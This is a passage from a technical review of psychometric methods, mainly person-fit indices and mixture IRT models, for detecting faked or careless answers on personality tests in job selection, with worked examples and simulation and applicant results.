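Evidence on individuals still suggests that fakers answer consistently. The Minnesota inventory has a scale that counts contradictory answers to pairs of items with similar or opposite content. Zickar and Drasgow describe an experiment by Wetter and colleagues in which this scale identified people who had filled in the answer sheet without seeing the questions. But people who simulated a moderate or severe psychological disturbance contradicted themselves about as often, on average, as honest respondents.

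Holt (2002), in *Using Appropriateness Measurement to Detect Realistic Faking of Personality Tests*, found the same with general person-fit statistics. Test takers told to fake had different average scores from those told to be honest, but neither of two popular indices, one of them Z3 (an older name for lz), distinguished the groups. Unlike Zickar and Drasgow's index, these statistics don't use a list of fakeable items. Based on the 24-item example, we would therefore expect them to fail if the faked items are spread over all difficulties.

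There is also evidence that applicants don't distort all items alike. In *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses*, Seitz et al. (2025) analysed 3,046 applicants' answers to a personality test in a real selection procedure. Their model included a tendency to fake, weighted differently for each item based on a pilot study. Adding this tendency significantly improved the model's fit, even after allowing for response styles such as a preference for extreme answers. Items plausibly differ in this way because applicants also want to seem credible and stay true to themselves, as Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026) suggest in *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*.

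These findings are compatible with Zickar and Robie's. A sample of 3,046 people can reveal small departures from a uniform shift that are far too weak to identify one faker from a few dozen answers. Zickar and Robie also found that, at the group level, faking added variance that the items shared but that was unrelated to the traits they were supposed to measure. When fakers raise their answers on several traits together, the correlations between answers increase, although each person's pattern may remain ordinary.

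### The slope of the person response function

Another group of studies looks for faking in the slope of the person response function. Reise proposed the method in 2000. It uses a multilevel logistic regression, in which the log-odds that a person endorses an item are

intercept + slope × item difficulty,

and both the intercept and the slope can vary between people. The slope is normally negative. LaHuis and Copeland (2009), in *Investigating Faking Using a Multilevel Logistic Regression Approach to Measuring Person Fit*, suggest that a less negative slope may indicate faking. Someone who exaggerates on the most demanding items but overlooks some easier ones would have a flatter curve. The regression can also test whether characteristics of the person, such as being an applicant, predict the slope. Kleinbub and Seitz cite this work as an example of person-fit indices in their list of common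 ways to detect faking.

Uniform faking can't be detected here either. Under the Rasch model with a discrimination of 1, the log-odds for a uniform faker are θ + δ − b, where δ is the shift from faking. This shift raises the intercept by δ but leaves the slope on b at −1.

The slope is also a valid measure of person fit only if all items discriminate equally, because otherwise the item curves cross, as they do in the 2PL. Conijn gives an example with an easier item of discrimination 2 and a harder one of discrimination 0.5. For three honest people with θ at −2.5, 0 and 2.5, the slopes between these items are 0.6, −1.3 and −3.1. All three people's answers follow the 2PL exactly, but the first person is more likely to endorse the harder item, which looks like severe misfit.

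Conijn and her co-authors also showed that the regression makes incompatible assumptions about how slopes and intercepts vary, even when discriminations are equal. They simulated 1,000 data sets per condition, each with 500 people answering 50 items. In one condition where people's fit differed a lot, the method found only about half of the true variance in slopes with estimated item and person parameters, as in practice, and in another where the differences were modest, it found none.

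Day applied the method to 507 applicants and 302 current employees at a customer call centre. Because earlier research suggested that applicants fake more, Day expected them to have flatter slopes. Instead, their slopes were significantly steeper for conscientiousness and openness, by 0.57 and 0.50, and did not differ significantly for extraversion. The model did not fit the other two traits well enough to compare slopes. Yet the applicants scored higher on all five personality traits and on a seven-item lie scale. So the applicants, who had probably faked more, fitted the model at least as well as the employees did.

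High scores on the lie scale did not predict flatter slopes either. They were not significantly related to the slope for conscientiousness or extraversion, and were associated with a steeper slope for openness. So a person-fit analysis at this call centre might have flagged more employees than applicants.

Day's explanation is that employees and applicants interpreted the questions differently. An employee may reject "I try to follow rules" because she always follows them and doesn't have to try. In the model, the probability of agreeing with an item keeps rising with the trait, so her answer looks like misfit. An applicant who simply gives the answer that sounds more conscientious fits the model.

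Conijn's criticism suggests that the result could be an artifact. If the easier items discriminated better, slopes would become steeper as θ rises, and the applicants' higher θ could produce the result without any difference in fit. The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to faking, since assignment was not random. Either way, the study does not support the idea that applicants' faking shows up as misfit.

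### Honest people who do not fit the trait

Some people don't fit the assumption behind personality scales that a trait means roughly the same for everyone. A man who is talkative with customers and silent with friends, for example, might give answers to a sociability scale that contradict each other even though each is true. Psychologists use "traitedness" for the degree to which a trait applies to a person, and call people to whom it hardly applies "untraited". Conijn considers low traitedness the cause that comes closest to the definition of person misfit.

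Reise and Waller (1993), in *Traitedness and the Assessment of Response Pattern Scalability*, proposed using lz to measure traitedness. They calculated lz for 1,000 people on the eleven scales of a personality questionnaire and found low agreement between a person's values on the two halves of a scale. This means that a single lz value for an individual is mostly chance. Reise and Waller still thought that researchers could use lz, cautiously, to learn something about how a person's traits are organized.

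However, observing people for longer reveals stable differences in fit. Conijn reports a study of 868 cardiac patients and their partners who completed an anxiety questionnaire on up to five occasions. Differences between people accounted for 31% of the variation in lz. Misfit was greater among patients with more psychological problems, a stronger disposition to anger, or less education, and it increased when patients were more anxious than they usually were. The questions were the same each time, so a person who read one in an unusual way could have misfitted repeatedly, which might explain some of the stability.

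According to Conijn et al., studies consistently find that people with more severe psychological symptoms are more likely to respond aberrantly. They cite, among others, Reise and Waller's study and one by Woods, Oltmanns and Turkheimer, who used the slope method on military recruits' answers to personality scales. These respondents may have been careless, confused or untraited, none of which requires an intention to deceive. A low lz doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

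Removing misfitting people does not necessarily make a test more useful either. In *Appropriateness fit and criterion-related validity*, Schmitt, Cortina and Whitney (1993) removed examinees with poorly fitting response patterns and checked how well the remaining examinees' test scores related to an outside criterion. Using a single-test version of lz to choose whom to remove had little effect on that relation. An index that combined several tests was more promising.

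Untraited people are a particular problem when the fakers are consistent. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 200 fake uniformly, 40 are honest but untraited, and 760 are honest and fit the trait. A statistic that flags half of the untraited people and 5% of everybody else will flag 10 fakers, 20 untraited people and 38 other honest applicants. Only 15% of the flagged applicants are fakers, compared with 20% of all applicants, so a flagged applicant is slightly less likely than average to have faked.

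## How mixture models separate latent classes

A mixture IRT model allows for several ways of answering within one sample and estimates how common each one is. Psychometricians first used such models mainly with ability tests, for example to find pupils who solve the same problems by different strategies.

### The mixture likelihood

The central formula gives the probability that a person picked at random from the population produces the pattern x:

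P(x) = Σ π_c ∫ P(x | θ, c) f(θ | c) dθ, summed over the classes c.

The class share π_c is the proportion of the population in class c. P(x | θ, c) is the probability of the response pattern for a member of that class with trait level θ. Local independence holds within each class, so this probability is again a product with one factor per item, using the item parameters of class c. The density f(θ | c) describes the distribution of the trait within the class. The person's θ and class are unknown, so the integral averages over trait levels and the sum averages over classes.

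Rost's *Rasch Models in Latent Classes* (1990) introduced the best-known model of this kind, the mixed Rasch model. It combines the Rasch model with latent class analysis, an older method of sorting people into groups by their answers. The Rasch model holds within each class, but the item difficulties may differ between classes. The analyst doesn't have to know in advance how large the classes are or which items each class finds hard.

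Suppose some pupils learned the material in the opposite order, so that for them item 6 of the six-item test is the easiest and item 1 the hardest. Ben, who passed items 4, 5 and 6, fits badly among the other pupils, but in this second class his pattern is as ordinary as Anna's is in the first.

In a mixed Rasch model, item difficulties can distinguish classes only if the items' relative difficulties differ. Making every item one unit easier for a class has the same effect as raising its members' θ by one unit, so Rost's model requires the difficulties in each class to sum to zero. People whose faking shifts every item equally therefore have the same item difficulties as honest people, and only their distribution of θ can distinguish them.

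In some classes, the trait may not affect responses at all. Yamamoto (1987), in *A Model That Combines IRT and Latent Class Models*, developed a hybrid model that describes some people with an IRT model and others with a fixed probability of passing each item. For the second kind of class, the formula has no θ and no integral. Yamamoto developed the model because IRT can't express whether an answer came from a correct rule or a particular misunderstanding (*Hybrid Model of IRT and Latent Class Models*, 1989). Pupils who always subtract the smaller digit from the larger, for example, pass and fail predictable items whatever their general ability.

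The same idea can describe a change of behaviour during a test. Everson and Yamamoto (1995), in *Modeling the Mixture of IRT and Pattern Responses*, used a hybrid model to find the item at which examinees short of time begin to answer at random. A model can treat each possible switching point as a separate class.

### The probability that one person belongs to a class

In this example, a population with two classes takes the six-item test. In the first class, which makes up 90% of the population, the Rasch model holds and θ is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% have an independent 50% chance of answering each item correctly.

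Clara passed items 1, 3 and 4. Averaged over θ, the probability of her pattern in the Rasch class is 0.0217. In the random class, every pattern has a probability of 1/64, or 0.0156. The posterior probability that she answered at random is the random class's contribution to P(x), divided by the total:

(0.1 × 0.0156) / (0.9 × 0.0217 + 0.1 × 0.0156) = 0.074.

The table gives the same calculation for other people with a score of 3 and repeats it for a population in which only 1% answer at random. The likelihood ratio compares the random class with the Rasch class.

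| Items passed | Probability in Rasch class | Likelihood ratio | Posterior if 10% are random | Posterior if 1% are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (Anna) | 0.161 | 0.10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1, 3, 4 (Clara) | 0.0217 | 0.72 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0.0080 | 2.0 | 18% | 2% |
| 1, 4, 6 | 0.0011 | 14 | 62% | 13% |
| 4, 5, 6 (Ben) | 0.00002 | 790 | 99% | 89% |

With two classes, the posterior odds are

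π_aberrant / π_normal × P(x | aberrant) / P(x | normal).

The second factor is the likelihood ratio from optimal person-fit testing, and the first weights it by the class shares. Ranking people by their posterior therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio, but the mixture model uses a different cutoff. Analysts usually assign each person to the more probable class, so the cutoff rises as aberrance becomes rarer. They flag anyone whose ratio exceeds 9 if the aberrant share is 10%, and 99 if it is 1%. In the table, the person who passed items 1, 4 and 6 is flagged at 10% but not at 1%.

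The posterior probability is also the positive predictive value for a single response pattern. If the model is right, the average posterior probability among flagged people is the expected share of flags that are correct.

A posterior is easy to misread if one ignores the class shares. If 10% of the sample are careless, a response pattern must be 13.5 times as likely under careless answering as under attentive answering to raise the posterior to 0.60. Such a pattern is quite informative, though still too weak to settle whether the person was careless. Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, suggest that a posterior of 0.60 means the pattern provides little information, which would be true if half the sample were careless.

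### Estimating the classes

In practice, the analyst doesn't know the class shares or the item parameters. The parameters in each class would be easy to estimate if the analyst knew who belonged to it, and class probabilities would be easy to calculate if the parameters were known. The usual solution is the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between these two tasks.

The program needs starting values for the shares and item parameters, often random guesses. It uses them to calculate every respondent's posterior class probabilities, as in the table. It then re-estimates the parameters, counting each person in each class in proportion to those probabilities. With a starting share of 10%, Clara counts as 0.93 of a person when the program estimates the Rasch difficulties, and Ben counts as 0.01.

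The new class share is the average posterior. If the five people in the table were the whole sample, the share of random responders would rise from 10% to 37%. In the next round, this higher share alone would raise Clara's posterior from 7% to 30%. The likelihood of the data never falls between rounds, and the procedure ends when it has almost stopped rising. A real analysis needs far more than five people, but the example shows how strongly a person's classification can depend on the rest of the sample.

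The algorithm may stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Analysts therefore repeat it from different starting values and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Uglanova and colleagues used 25 random starts for each data set. Braeken and van Laar used 100 and continued the 20 most promising to the end, but in 8 of 3,600 simulated data sets the program reached its best solution only once.

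Mixed Rasch models are also prone to label switching. Their classes have no natural order, so the group labeled class 1 in one run may be class 2 in the next. This doesn't affect the fit, but researchers running simulations must match the estimated classes to the true ones. *The Mixture Distribution Polytomous Rasch Model Used to Account for Response Styles* (Cho, 2013) reports both label switching and runs that did not converge.

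### Exploratory and confirmatory classes

The mixed Rasch model is exploratory because the analyst chooses only the number of classes, then interprets each class from its item parameters. *Psychometric Modeling to Identify Examinees' Strategy Differences during Testing* describes how new classes form from people whose answers fit the existing classes poorly because their pattern of item difficulties is different. If spatial items are easy for one class and verbal items are easy for another, the analyst might name the classes after two solution strategies. The names are interpretations, and differences in examinees' training could produce the same difficulties.

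Some classes are also much easier to separate than others. Cho simulated rating-scale answers from people with different response styles. The model distinguished people who tend to agree with everything from the others almost perfectly. It was worst at separating people who favour the middle category from ordinary respondents.

In a confirmatory model, the analyst specifies the aberrant class beforehand. *Testing Students with Special Educational Needs in Large-Scale Assessments* defines a class of random guessers for a reading test. Their chance of answering an item correctly is one divided by its number of answer options, whatever their ability. These probabilities are fixed, so the data determine only how many guessers there are and who they probably are.

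Uglanova and colleagues specify carelessness more loosely. In their careless class, the content of an item doesn't matter, so all items have the same parameters. Answers depend on a personal preference for higher or lower answer categories instead of on the trait. If these preferences are extremely strong, each person in the class ticks one box throughout, and if there are none, the answers are independent of each other. One class can therefore cover several forms of carelessness. Only the careless class has equal item parameters, which also rules out label switching.

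The researchers tested this model on simulated questionnaires with 5, 10 or 20 items and samples of 500 people, of whom 10% were careless. The model correctly classified more than 90% of attentive people in every condition, but the share of careless people it detected varied greatly. Detection was generally better with longer scales, items that varied in difficulty (how readily people endorse them), and items worded in both directions. When all items are worded in the same direction, the researchers recommend using at least 20 items of varied difficulty to classify individuals.

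As with lz, people who gave the same answer throughout were a particular problem when all items were keyed in the same direction. If the items also discriminated strongly, the estimated share of careless respondents fell to as little as 6%, and longer scales made the underestimate worse. For the other kinds of carelessness, short scales of similar items produced estimates that were too high, up to about 14%.

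Some models fall between the two types. *A novel CFA+EFA model to detect aberrant respondents* (Cao, Finos and colleagues, 2023) specifies which items measure which trait in the honest class but leaves the structure of the aberrant class open. The aberrant class can then fit correlations that the honest class doesn't allow. In simulated faking data, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest people cleared was at least 0.96 for extreme fakers, but between 0.68 and 0.85 for slight ones.

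A specified class can still have the wrong label. In the two-class example, Ben has a 99% probability of being a random responder. But if he is the able person from the earlier example who failed the easy items on purpose, his pattern is about 20 times as likely as under coin tossing. The posterior is 99% only because the model has no class for deliberate failure. Braeken and van Laar stress that people are classified by the kind of pattern their answers resemble, whatever their reasons for answering that way.

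### Choosing the number of classes

Analysts usually fit a model with one class, then two, then three, and compare them. Adding a class can hardly lower the likelihood, since the larger model can always reproduce the smaller one, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. Two common criteria are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2 log L + 2d

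BIC = −2 log L + d log N.

Here L is the likelihood of all the data, d is the number of estimated parameters, N is the number of respondents, and lower values are better. On a 28-item test, a second mixed Rasch class adds about 30 parameters. AIC is lower for two classes if the log-likelihood rises by more than 30. For BIC to be lower, the rise must exceed 96 with 600 respondents and 114 with 2,000.

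BIC's stricter penalty generally helps. In Cho's simulations, BIC was the most effective criterion for finding the right number of classes. Uglanova and colleagues found that BIC never selected the two-class model when their simulated samples contained no careless people. But they generated the attentive answers from the same model they then fitted, so the result doesn't show what happens when attentive people depart from the model in harmless ways.

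### Spurious classes

A spurious class improves the model's fit even though the population contains no separate group. In *Robustness of Mixture IRT Models to Violations of Latent Normality*, Sen (2014) generated 50 data sets per condition. The same item parameters applied to everybody, but θ was not always normally distributed. Sen then fitted one- and two-class models, both of which assumed a normal θ. The table gives the number of data sets in which BIC wrongly selected two mixed Rasch classes.

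| Distribution of θ | 10 items, 600 people | 10 items, 2,000 people | 28 items, 600 people | 28 items, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Skewed | 9 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 47 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Two peaks | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When θ had two peaks, BIC selected the wrong number of classes every time. A single normal curve has only one peak, so two classes, each with its own normal curve, fit the distribution better. Everyone still answers in the same way, and the classes only separate people with low θ from people with high θ. The same difference separates honest people from uniform fakers, so such a class is not by itself evidence of faking.

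Larger samples can make the problem worse. Suppose a second class improves the log-likelihood by 0.1 per person because the trait isn't normal. On the 28-item test, the total gain is 60 with 600 people, which is below BIC's threshold of 96. With 2,000 people the gain is 200, well above the threshold of 114. The gain grows in proportion to the sample size, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. This probably explains why the uniform condition with 28 items went from 1 error to 50.

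AIC did worse than BIC even when traits were normally distributed, as assumed. It selected two mixed Rasch classes in 117 of 200 data sets, compared with 12 for BIC.

Sen concludes that mixture models based on the 2PL are more robust. This is true for trait distributions with two peaks, where BIC chose a second 2PL class in only 1 of 200 data sets. But the estimated discriminations in that condition were typically off by more than 1.5, compared with about 0.1 for normally distributed traits on the same tests. The model seems to have fit the unusual distribution by distorting the discriminations instead of adding a class. With skewed traits, the 2PL mixture was less robust than the mixed Rasch model, producing 92 spurious classes in 200 data sets compared with 37.

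Non-normal traits are common enough for this to matter. Sen cites Micceri's review of 440 distributions, mostly of test scores, in which almost a third had two or more peaks. Rost's original estimation method should be less vulnerable because it conditions on the total score. It therefore doesn't require the trait to be normally distributed within each class, though it still assumes that the Rasch model is correct.

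A wrong item model can also create classes. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 3. The probability of passing it is 5% for someone with θ = −1 and 95% for someone with θ = 1. A Rasch model with a discrimination of 1 would give these probabilities if the item's difficulty were 2 for the first person and −2 for the second. A mixed Rasch model can approximate this by putting weaker and stronger people into separate classes with different difficulties for the item. Sen describes simulations by Alexeev, Templin and Cohen in which a single highly discriminating item was enough to produce a second class.

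Tests that measure several traits can also produce spurious classes. *A Relation between a Between-item Multidimensional IRT Model and the Mixture Rasch* shows that a Rasch-type model with a separate trait for each group of items is formally equivalent to a continuous mixture of Rasch models. Suppose a test contains algebra and geometry. A pupil who is better at geometry answers as if all the geometry items were easier, and the size of this difference varies continuously across pupils. An analyst who fits two classes will divide this continuous range into two groups. In simulations reported in *The Impact of Missing Data on the Dichotomous Mixture*, Lee (2012) found that missing answers can produce spurious classes too.

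Confirmatory models offer some protection, because a class with fixed properties can't adapt to every defect of the main model. Braeken and van Laar recommend well-defined aberrant classes for this reason. But a class of purely random responders adds only one parameter, its share of the sample. With 1,000 people, adding the class improves BIC if the log-likelihood rises by just 3.5. A modest number of honest but untraited people, whose answers look somewhat random, might produce that rise.

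### Aberrant respondents in the calibration sample

Careless respondents in the calibration sample distort the item parameters, and mixture models can also reduce this distortion. Random answers weaken the correlations between items, so the items seem to discriminate less than they do, and random response patterns look less surprising. To prevent this, Braeken and van Laar estimate the item parameters and a random class together, so that people who are probably answering at random hardly affect the parameters.

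They tested this on a difficult case, a questionnaire scale of eight items with four answer categories each. The samples contained 1,000 or 4,000 people, of whom none, 10% or 20% answered at random. The items were weakly or strongly related to the trait. Ordinary respondents of average θ used all four categories equally, favoured the middle ones, or favoured those at one end. Combining these factors gave 36 conditions, with 100 data sets each.

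When the samples contained random responders and the analysis ignored them, the estimated discriminations were about 13% too low on average. The error was much larger in one example with strong items and a preference for the middle categories, where a true discrimination of 1.78 was estimated as 1.13. Including a class for random responders in the model brought the average bias close to zero. *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* also reports that a mixture model removed the bias in discriminations caused by fakers.

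Braeken and van Laar compared the mixture model's classifications with those of a likelihood ratio based on the uncorrected parameters, using a cutoff meant to flag 5% of ordinary respondents. In samples without random responders, the ratio flagged about 6% of people. The mixture model flagged nobody in 90% of these samples and at most 2.5% of people in the rest. When 10% of people answered at random, 78% of the mixture model's flags were correct, compared with 65% of the ratio's. When 20% answered at random, about 80% of each method's flags were correct.

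Better item parameters may explain only part of this advantage. At a base rate of 10%, a method that flags 5% of ordinary respondents can't have a positive predictive value above 69%, even if it catches every random responder. The mixture model doesn't have this limit because it adjusts its cutoff to the estimated share of random responders. Comparing the methods at equal false-positive rates would show how much the corrected parameters contribute.

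Performance also depended on how ordinary respondents used the answer scale. When they favoured the middle categories, the flagged respondents' posterior probability of being aberrant averaged above 0.97. When ordinary answers leaned towards one end, the average was only 0.64 to 0.70, so about a third of the flags would be expected to be wrong. Braeken and van Laar consider the method good enough for research, but not as the sole basis for important decisions about individuals.

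The simulated random responders chose every category with equal probability, as the model assumed, but the experiments with conscripts showed that real careless people may not. The correction will then be incomplete. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (Itaya and Hayashi, 2025) proposes a method for the Rasch model that requires no description of the aberrant behaviour. One version weights each person's influence on the item parameters by the probability of their response pattern, raised to a power β. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary estimation. With β = 0.1, Ben would have 41% of Anna's influence, and with β = 0.5 only about 1%.

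The method performed better than existing ones in the paper's simulations with aberrant answers. But a higher β also reduces the influence of honest people with unusual patterns, which makes the estimates less precise. The method has no aberrant class, so it doesn't estimate each person's probability of belonging to one. An analyst who wants to identify aberrant responders would still need a person-fit statistic, but could calculate it from better item parameters.

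## What mixture models have found about faking

In *Uncovering Faking Samples in Applicant, Incumbent, and Experimental Data Sets* (2004), Zickar, Gibby and Robie looked for faking with an exploratory mixture model, a version of the mixed Rasch model for rating scales in which classes differed only in their thresholds. A threshold is the trait level at which a person is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". Among job applicants, they found three classes whose thresholds differed in order and spacing, and interpreted them as honest people, slight fakers and extreme fakers.

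Robie, Brown and Beaty (2007) make these names plausible. They asked people to think aloud while filling in a personality questionnaire as if applying for a job. Some considered only themselves, some only the ideal applicant, and others both. But someone wondering aloud what the employer wants is much more direct evidence of faking than membership in a latent class. As *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* points out, exploratory classes may reflect some other response tendency.

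### Other ways to get a high-scoring class

The best-known alternative is extreme response style, a preference for the ends of a rating scale regardless of the question. For example, two honest people with θ = 1 might answer an item with five options, scored 0 to 4. The first person's four thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The second person prefers extreme answers, so all four thresholds are 0. Under the usual Rasch model for rating scales, the first person chooses the top answer 26% of the time and scores 2.9 on average, while the second chooses it 64% of the time and averages 3.5.

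At low trait levels, the second person would overuse the bottom answer instead. But few applicants score low on desirable traits, so in a selection test the class with extreme response style would mostly look like people who exaggerate their virtues. Exploratory analyses of rating scales have often found two classes with different distances between thresholds. Researchers usually interpret these as differences in response style, but they can interpret the same kind of result as faking when the respondents are job applicants.

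Real trait differences can produce a high-scoring class too. Sen's simulations of two-peaked traits showed that a mixture model may split people who all answer by the same process into a low and a high class. Finding a larger high class among applicants than among employees wouldn't help much to distinguish faking from real trait differences, because a tendency to apply for jobs that suit one's character would produce the same result.

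People may also fake towards different ideals. Kleinbub and Seitz describe a study by Ziegler in which students imagined applying for a psychology degree. Psychology students presented themselves as less neurotic than they were, while students of other subjects presented themselves as more neurotic. Frick cites another study in which people told to fake described themselves as more agreeable when applying for a nursing job than for a job as a manager. An exploratory model could put two groups of fakers into separate classes, and an analyst might mistake the less extreme group for honest responders.

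The most desirable answer is not always at the end of the scale, which helps to distinguish faking from an extreme response style. If moderate agreement looks best, fakers should converge on it, while people with an extreme response style should still choose the ends. To use this difference, an analyst needs to know how desirable each answer is.

### Faking that comes and goes

Brown and Böckenholt (2022), in *Intermittent Faking of Personality Profiles in High-Stakes Assessments*, object to assigning each person to one class for the whole questionnaire. Applicants have no reason to fake where the truth already looks good, and many want to remain honest in their own eyes, so they may fake only some answers. A person who fakes half of the answers has a total score between those of an honest person and a complete faker, and a model with fixed classes may produce a spurious class in between.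 Brown and Böckenholt therefore regard "slight fakers" as an artefact. They think it unlikely that anyone would aim for a profile that is only half good.

That last argument is not very convincing. Kleinbub and Seitz suggest that some applicants aim for moderate agreement because they fear that a perfect profile would look like a lie, so a middle class could contain cautious fakers, occasional fakers, or both.

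Brown and Böckenholt's own model assigns a class to each answer, or to each scale score, instead of to each person. An honest answer depends on the trait in question:

answer tendency = intercept + loading × trait + error.

In Brown and Böckenholt's model, faked answers have different intercepts and loadings from honest ones, and they reflect a single self-presentation factor instead of the trait. People also differ in how often they fake. A person's "grade of membership" in each class, honest or faked, is the proportion of their answers that belong to it. Seitz and Ulitzsch report that when Brown and Böckenholt applied the model to archived recruitment data, about 49% of the modelled responses were honest and 51% were faked.

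This model needs only the answers applicants gave in the selection procedure, but the analyst never observes how the same people would have answered without a job at stake. The label "faked" therefore depends on the model's assumptions about what honest and faked answers look like.

Frick's Faking Mixture model uses both kinds of answers from the same people. It applies to forced-choice questionnaires, in which people rank a block of statements by how well each describes them. Test developers try to match the statements in a block for desirability, so that no ranking looks better than another. The model gives the probability of ranking r as

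P(r) = F × q_r + (1 − F) × h_r.

F is the probability that the person fakes this block, q_r is the probability that a faker chooses ranking r, and h_r is the probability that this person would choose r when answering honestly. Frick calculates h_r from the person's low-stakes answers and then fits the rest of the model to the high-stakes answers. Estimating everything together would take too much computation with the software usually available.

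The chance of faking depends on the person and the block:

F = Φ(η + α), where α = Φ⁻¹( Σ (q_r − q̄)² ).

Here η is the person's tendency to fake, α is the block's fakability, q̄ is the average of the q_r, and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A block of three statements has six rankings. Suppose 70% of fakers would choose the same ranking and 6% each of the others. Then α is −0.41, and a person with η = 1 has a 72% chance of faking the block. If fakers are nearly indifferent, with 25% choosing one ranking and 15% each of the others, α is −2.39 and the same person's chance is 8%.

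Under the formula, faking is impossible when the statements are perfectly matched on desirability. This is a little odd, because a motivated applicant who can't tell which ranking is best might pick one at random instead of answering honestly. But Frick intends the model for improving questionnaires, not for identifying fakers or correcting their scores. In an empirical test, matching the statements on desirability was necessary but not sufficient to make a questionnaire resistant to faking.

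Guenole, Brown and Lim's study also had an honest and a faked set of answers from each person, which lets researchers compare a suspected faker's answers with the same person's honest ones. This design is of little use in ordinary recruitment, where an employer has only one set of answers and can't tell applicants that a second one doesn't count.

### Three specified strategies

Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser built a confirmatory model around the strategies from the think-aloud study. Applicants need to answer only under high stakes, as in Brown and Böckenholt's model, but a separate pilot sample must also rate how desirable each answer to each item would be for someone applying for the job.

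For an item with seven answers, numbered k = 0 to 6, the probability of each answer is proportional to

exp(a_S kθ + a_F d_k η + c_k).

People with a higher trait level θ are more likely to choose higher answers, and people with a higher faking score η are more likely to choose desirable ones. The desirability of answer k, d_k, is rated on a scale from 0 to 6. The slopes a_S and a_F set the strength of the effects of θ and η, and the intercept c_k sets how popular answer k is in general.

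The model can represent faking towards the middle of the scale. Suppose that the desirability ratings for an item are 0, 2, 4, 6, 4, 2 and 0, that a_F is 0.75, and that the trait and the intercepts favour no answer. A person with η = 0 then chooses the middle answer 14% of the time, compared with 64% for a person with η = 1.

The three classes differ in whether answers depend on traits, the faking score, or both. The faking slope, a_F, is zero in the traits-only class, and the trait slope, a_S, is zero in the faking-only class. Both slopes are nonzero in the mixed class. The intercepts also differ between classes, but the nonzero slopes are the same.

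The equation also shows when the model can't separate faking from the trait. If desirability rises steadily with the answer, so that d_k = k, the first two terms become

a_S k(θ + (a_F / a_S)η).

If the ratio a_F / a_S is the same for every item on a scale, faking produces the same uniform shift that made Dora, the job applicant who answered as a more conscientious person would, undetectable. This equivalence can fail if the best answer to some items lies below the top response option, if faking affects some items more strongly than others, or if the faking score raises several traits at once.

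### Simulated accuracy

In simulations, the model classified people very accurately. Each data set contained 1,500 people who answered 30 items on three traits, and class sizes varied across ten conditions with 30 data sets each. When more than one class was present, the model correctly classified between 96.9% and 98.5% of a class's members. When only one class existed, it assigned almost nobody to the other two.

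These hit rates probably overstate the accuracy for real applicants. The simulation drew each item's intercepts independently for each class, which made the classes very different. For people with average trait and faking scores, the difference between two classes in the log-odds of choosing the top answer over the bottom one had a standard deviation of 4. With the average slope, a change of one unit in θ moves these log-odds by 4.5. A typical difference between classes was therefore as large as a shift of almost one standard deviation in θ, up or down at random from item to item. With thirty such items, classification is easy. Real fakers' intercepts are more likely to shift towards desirable answers, which looks more like a change in the traits or the faking score.

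### Applicants to three employers

The researchers then analysed applicants' answers to 31 items on emotional stability, extraversion and conscientiousness. The applicants, all in Germany, were seeking bank apprenticeships, police traineeships or jobs as insurance agents.

| Applicants | Number | Traits only | Mixed | Faking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 3,046 | 38.4% | 52.0% | 9.6% |
| Police | 1,824 | 44.0% | 46.8% | 9.2% |
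| Insurance | 2,007 | 27.0% | 57.4% | 15.6% |

On these figures, between 56% and 73% of applicants let desirability influence their answers. Other methods generally give lower estimates. Griffith and colleagues, whom Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser cite, retested job applicants anonymously and found that 30% to 50% had significantly raised their scores when applying.

The three-class model fitted better than single-class models in all three data sets. But each additional class added 186 intercepts, six per item, and the researchers didn't compare the model with a rival mixture that had equally flexible intercepts. The better fit suggests that applicants answer in different ways, but it doesn't establish that these ways are honesty and faking, because a mixture of response styles might also have fitted better than the single-class models.

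The classes' average scores are more informative, and they match what the faking interpretation predicts. Where the most desirable answer was the top one, the faking-only class scored highest and the traits-only class lowest. The differences were smaller where the most desirable answer was just below the top, and not substantial where it was near the middle.

However, averages can't completely rule out extreme response style. On an item whose best answer is in the middle, people with that style may choose both ends about equally often, so their average will also be near the middle. The spread of their answers would reveal the difference. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses*, an earlier analysis of the same bank applicants, offers some reassurance because a faking factor improved model fit even after allowing for response styles, but it did not divide people into classes.

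The model assumes that all classes have the same average and variance on every trait, so the intercepts capture the differences in their answers. If members of the traits-only class really are less conscientious than the others, the model will treat that as a difference in how the classes respond. The researchers suggest anchoring the classes with items that work identically in all of them, such as items with neutral desirability, but their data contained no anchor items.

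Class membership was also related to scores on other tests. Bank applicants who scored one standard deviation higher on an integrity test had about four times the odds of being in the traits-only class rather than the mixed class. The association with intelligence was nearly as strong. The faking-only class had the lowest scores on both. Achievement motivation predicted class membership only among police applicants, and it was higher in their faking-only class.

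The model used these scores when it estimated the classes, so this isn't independent confirmation. Seitz and Ulitzsch later fitted a three-class model without the scores to the same police applicants and estimated the faking-only share at 4.2% instead of 9.2%. The 95% intervals did not overlap. The priors also differed slightly, so the scores may not account for the whole change. Still, the size of the smallest class evidently depends a good deal on how the analyst sets up the model.

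The faking-only class could also be interpreted as a class of careless respondents, because its members' answers do not depend on their traits, which is also true of people who don't read the questions. Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser think carelessness is very rare when a job is at stake, but they acknowledge that a simpler version of the class, without a faking factor, might be hard to distinguish from inattentive respondents.

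### Changing the stakes

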